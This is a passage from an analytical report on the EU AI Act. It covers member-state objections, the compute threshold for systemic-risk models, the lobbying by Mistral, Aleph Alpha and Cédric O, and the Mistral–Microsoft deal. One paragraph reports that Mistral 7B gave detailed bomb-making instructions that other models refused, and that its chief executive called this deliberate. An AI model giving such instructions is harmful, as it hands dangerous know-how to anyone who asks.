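Austria repeated its objections when the Council adopted the law in May, and the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reproduces them in full. The Austrian government considered the exceptions for live facial recognition too broad, and thought the Act should have banned police searches of recordings, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. It also doubted that rules on policing belonged in a law regulating the market.

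Austria also objected to the rules on regulatory sandboxes, which the German ministries counted among their successes. Companies testing products in a sandbox would be exempt from fines, and Austria argued that EU data protection law allows no such exemption. It found the permission to reuse personal data in sandboxes far too vague. To protect consumers, it wanted the Commission to be able to add products such as virtual assistants to the high-risk list.

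Slovakia had smaller concerns. It asked the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system in line with international work, such as the OECD's, and put on record its view that member states could still regulate people's private use of AI (Slovak Republic, 2024).

### From endorsement to law

The endorsement authorised the presidency's letter promising Parliament that the Council would accept the text unchanged, but it did not make the Act law. Parliament cites the letter, dated 2 February, in its formal position. A government that wanted to change an article after that would have had to persuade the Council to break a written commitment. Much of the detail was still undecided, however, because the Commission had about 20 pieces of secondary legislation to write.

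Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, four weeks earlier than planned. Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports that the ministers adopted it unanimously on 21 May. At the adoption, France put its own statement on record, welcoming the law and reminding the Commission of the promises made on 2 February. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

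### The training-data summary since 2024

In December 2024, a task force of the Culture Ministry's advisory council on copyright, CSPLA (2024), proposed a template for the summary that France could put forward in Brussels. A month later, Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the Culture and Economy ministries were still split over the summary. In its paper to the Commission, France therefore asked cautiously for a balance between trade secrets and copyright, much as the Commission had in its statement a year before.

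The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Mistral among the developers they cover, along with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The training data summary remained public, so France did not get the third party it wanted. Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template*, which describes a draft of the template, says the Commission designed it to provide enough detail without exposing trade secrets.

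This makes the French fear about recipes look exaggerated, although the design of a form cannot show what competitors will learn from completed ones. After the duties took effect, the French Ministry of Culture claimed a success for rights holders, saying it had got French positions on copyright into the code of practice, including a reminder that following the code does not replace compliance with copyright law.

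### The threshold since 2024

France had a stronger case on the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated had passed 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Two of the 33 were French: Mistral Large, at about 1.1 × 10^25, and Mistral Large 2, at about 2.1 × 10^25. Both estimates are rough, and Mistral Large may have fallen below the threshold.

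The Council's original figure of 10^26 would have covered far fewer models. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, exceed 10^26. But a higher threshold would also cover more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

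The Act reserves the stricter tier for risks specific to the most advanced models, and by that standard the 10^25 threshold is out of date. Whether an old threshold does much harm is debatable. A model does not become safer because newer ones have overtaken it, so there is a case for keeping the duties on models at the level of GPT-4.

Providers can contest the classification. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says that they must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and can argue at the same time that their model poses no systemic risk. A small developer can therefore avoid the stricter duties, but it has to make the case itself.

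The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This leaves the timing largely to the Commission, and the regular update that France thought it had secured has no fixed schedule.

In January 2025, France asked for a new threshold by 2 August, when the duties would start, and did not get one. Just before that date, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had both pushed for a higher threshold to relieve local firms. Experts who did not share that commercial interest also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers. Bengio also wanted providers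 to be able to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September.

By February 2026, the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It planned to postpone work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which France had also wanted updated. In April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the existing one in the coming months.

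The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Both Mistral models on Epoch AI's list have until August 2027 to comply because they were on the market before August 2025.

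## What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted, and how much they influenced

In November 2023, the French and German governments turned against rules for foundation models. They argued that the rules would hurt domestic AI companies, IAPP reported. The two companies that mattered most were Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral was less than seven months old and had about twenty employees. Aleph Alpha, founded in 2019, sold language models to companies and public authorities. Both lobbied for lighter rules, and campaign groups later accused them of having "captured" the lawmaking process.

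### The companies' argument

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C, but they don't ban C. Mensch thought language models should be treated the same way because he saw "nothing in their behaviour" that justified an exception.

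Mistral had already put this view into practice. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), the company's first model, Mistral 7B, gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, while ChatGPT and models from Google and Meta refused. Mensch said this "was not a mistake". He thought application developers should decide what their applications may answer, but accepted that Mistral should supply the tools for this.

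Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral, used a similar comparison before a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026, saying that there are no rules for hammers, only a rule against hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Her reply identifies the weakness of all these comparisons, because a language model's developer shapes its answers through the choice of training data and methods before any customer uses it.

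The companies also made the economic argument that the same duty takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, because a developer needs lawyers and compliance staff whether it has twenty employees or a hundred thousand. Aleph Alpha (2023) said that legal uncertainty must not harm smaller providers and warned that rules stricter than those elsewhere would put Europe at a disadvantage.

Mensch later told the same inquiry that Mistral had five people working on compliance with the AI Act, data protection law and copyright law, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Mistral had 1,000 employees by then, so the five made up 0.5 per cent of its staff. In December 2023 it had 22 employees, and a team of five would have been nearly a quarter of the company. Mensch said that Mistral could now cope, but that a new founder might get scared and move to the United States.

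This is a good argument against the law Parliament first wanted, which would have made every provider of a foundation model account for its foreseeable risks. It is weaker against the December deal, which requires risk assessments only above the computing threshold, because a company that can afford that much computation can usually afford a compliance team. O expected powerful models to become easier to train, in which case smaller firms would reach the threshold too. But he also told the deputies that developers above it must seek authorisation, when they only have to notify the Commission.

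The main objection to regulating only applications is that the companies building them cannot correct faults in models they cannot inspect. A firm that rents access to a closed model can filter its answers, but it cannot examine the training data or repair the model. As Bareis had argued, application-only rules would still leave such a firm paying for compliance. Mistral's concern for small firms is therefore also a reason to place some duties on model developers.

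Mistral had a partial answer, because anyone could download and alter its early models. Its customers could test and retrain them, which OpenAI's customers could not do with GPT-4, but they still had to trust Mistral about the training data. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb can also run a downloaded model at home, with no application maker to regulate.

### Cédric O and the ethics authority

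O (his full surname) was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. According to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion piece in Social Europe by the campaigner Bram Vranken, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations.

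O also campaigned in public. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate compliance costs, and he wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. In October 2023, the technology site VentureBeat reported him as saying that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form.

His former office made this controversial. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which checks former ministers' new jobs for conflicts of interest, had allowed him to set up a consultancy with conditions. Its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) barred him from lobbying the ministries for the economy, finance or digital affairs until 20 May 2025. It also barred him from lobbying ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, for three years after they stopped working together.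 These included Bruno Le Maire, whose Economy Ministry led the French campaign against the deal.

The authority also barred O from holding a stake in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to make decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office, so his stake, which reportedly earned him €23 million, probably did not break this condition. The authority did advise him to consult it before investing in any digital business. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, describes the condition too broadly, as a ban on owning shares in technology companies.

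The ban on lobbying is more awkward for him. It did not cover the EU institutions, or the French president, who is not formally a member of the government. But Corporate Europe Observatory credits O with an "outsized role" in shaping the French position. If he did this by lobbying the Economy Ministry, he broke the ban, but an open letter and work in Brussels would not have broken it. The government also sought his views itself. He and Mensch sat alongside representatives of Google and Meta on the generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up in September 2023.

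The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). In February 2026 Philippe Latombe, a member of the National Assembly, described a case that matches O's to the authority's president, Jean Maïa, without naming O. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and that a new inspection plan should help (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). Neither man said that O had broken the rules.

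Critics also accused O of changing sides. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) describes an argument on X in which Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told O that former officeholders should stay out of politics "related to their former portfolio". Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts O's lobbying with his statement as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation".

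O rejected this charge under oath in 2026, telling the inquiry that his positions had not changed at all. He said the rules on models had entered the negotiations in September 2023, long after he left office. Parliament had in fact adopted its version in June, but he was right that the dispute began after he stopped being a minister. His views are also more consistent than his critics suggest. He told the deputies that he favoured strict duties for risky uses of AI and regretted the postponement of the high-risk rules, especially where children were concerned. He now runs an educational AI company, so he was arguing for rules that would cost his own business money.

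### Access to the governments

Corporate Europe Observatory, working with LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France, found that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings between June and November 2023 with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, near Berlin. Aleph Alpha had joined the lobby register of the Bundestag (2023) that month and listed the AI Act among the laws that concerned it.

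Mistral's access was just as striking for so small a company. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after the company was founded. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

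In a joint statement before Parliament's final vote (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024), LobbyControl's Felix Duffy said that Aleph Alpha's privileged access "led to a watering down of the rules". The meetings are good evidence of access, but they do not by themselves prove that it weakened the rules, because a count of meetings does not show what the participants discussed or whether anyone changed their mind. Polu's post is more direct evidence that Macron listened to founders, but Polu did not say which announcement he meant and did not work for Mistral.

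### Did the two firms capture the law?

The campaigners have a serious case that the companies influenced the law. LobbyControl obtained documents in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate the application of AI models, not the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy took the same position in their joint paper of November 2023, after months of meetings with the companies. Parliament then lost much of what it had wanted. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, Parliament's draft would have required all providers of foundation models to address risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The final law kept such a duty only for models with systemic risk.

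Both chief executives were content with the result. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said that the current version was fine and that a lot of work had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". The law gives open-source models broad exemptions unless they pose a systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which gave its early models away.

But the argument for regulating AI's applications rather than the technology predates Mistral. OpenAI had put it to the EU just before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The Commission's original 2021 proposal also organised the law by use. French and German officials could therefore have taken the idea from several places, so its appearance in the joint paper does not show that they got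 it from the two start-ups.

The governments also had reasons of their own to want national AI champions. France's public investment bank took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds, according to Electron Libre, so the state had money at stake. Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the wide media coverage. Habeck said that Europe would not gain much from having the best regulation "but no European companies". A government that already held these views would invite the founder of a promising start-up to its retreat, so the meetings may have been partly a result of its policy.

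The law itself is the strongest evidence against capture. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in AIPressRoom's *EU ‘final’ talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, Mistral had led a push to exempt foundation models completely, and Parliament's negotiators appear to have resisted it. The law kept binding duties and fines in both tiers, and France then failed to win its last two demands.

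Corporate Europe Observatory understates these duties when it writes that "only a set of transparency rules remains", although its next sentence mentions the higher obligations for the largest models. Aleph Alpha was less happy with the deal in December 2023 than Andrulis later sounded. In its press release, the company "moderately" welcomed the deal, credited late changes with preventing overregulation "in certain areas", and called the requirements for models demanding.

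So "capture" is too strong a word. The two companies very probably encouraged Paris and Berlin to take a harder line, which helped to reduce the duties for models below the threshold, but it is much less clear how much of this would have happened without them. The campaigners' concern about unequal access is still fair. By their count, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, which left little time for anyone who wanted stricter rules.

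### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors endorsed the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft invested €15 million, a small sum compared with the $415 million Mistral had raised in December. More importantly, Mistral made its models available to Microsoft's customers in exchange for access to Microsoft's computing power, according to TIME.

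The news embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi had also asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations on the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's account of his reporting, many participants had noticed that the big American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

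Green members of the European Parliament asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency. The Commission also announced it would look at the companies' partnership under competition law. These questions did not delay Parliament's approval of the Act.

Mistral should have told the officials it lobbied for European independence that it was negotiating with Microsoft. But there is little evidence that it was acting as a front for Microsoft, even though Microsoft could benefit from its campaign. Mistral's founders had their own clear interest in avoiding rules on models, and the two companies wanted different things. Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable foundation models in a position paper of October 2023, while Mistral opposed rules for any foundation models.

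### Both firms since 2024

Mistral has continued to criticise the Act while complying with it. In March 2025, Mensch called the law premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state", and said Europe's fragmented market was a bigger problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). That July, Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the *Mistral AI* entry in Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software.

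In the same month, Mistral joined more than 45 business leaders in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reports that the request covered both the duties for general-purpose models, due a month later, and those for high-risk systems. Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML also signed, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. Mistral's two signatures do not contradict each other, because a company can prepare for a law and still ask for more time. The EU later delayed only the high-risk rules, which matter more to many of Mistral's customers than to Mistral as a developer of models.

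By May 2026 Mensch put Mistral's value at €12 billion and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. He said the company was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026 and earned about three quarters of its revenue in Europe. It runs its own computing clusters and sells AI applications to large businesses and public bodies. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) urges some caution, because Mistral had announced agreements with those three companies without disclosing their value. American funds own part of Mistral, but Mensch told the inquiry that the company refuses takeover offers and eventually wants to list on the stock market.

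The Act has not killed Mistral, though O had feared it might. When Chatelain pointed this out to him in 2026, O replied that Mistral had been founded before the Act and that the real question was whether anyone could found it now. Mistral's success does not settle that question, because the company had raised hundreds of millions of euros before the duties for models began.

Aleph Alpha has taken a different path from Mistral. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported in January that well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, which left Mistral as Europe's main contender. They did so before the Act's duties for such models began, so the cost of complying cannot have been the main cause. Aleph Alpha (2025) announced in May that it would offer PhariaAI, its software for running AI applications, on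 the cloud of the Schwarz Group, the German retail company that owns Lidl. Its customers there are businesses and public authorities that want to keep control of their data.

The German government had opposed rules on foundation models partly to protect Aleph Alpha, a German company that developed them. Little more than a year after the ambassadors' vote, Aleph Alpha was presenting itself mainly as a supplier of business software. It still had an entry in the German lobby register on 31 July 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).
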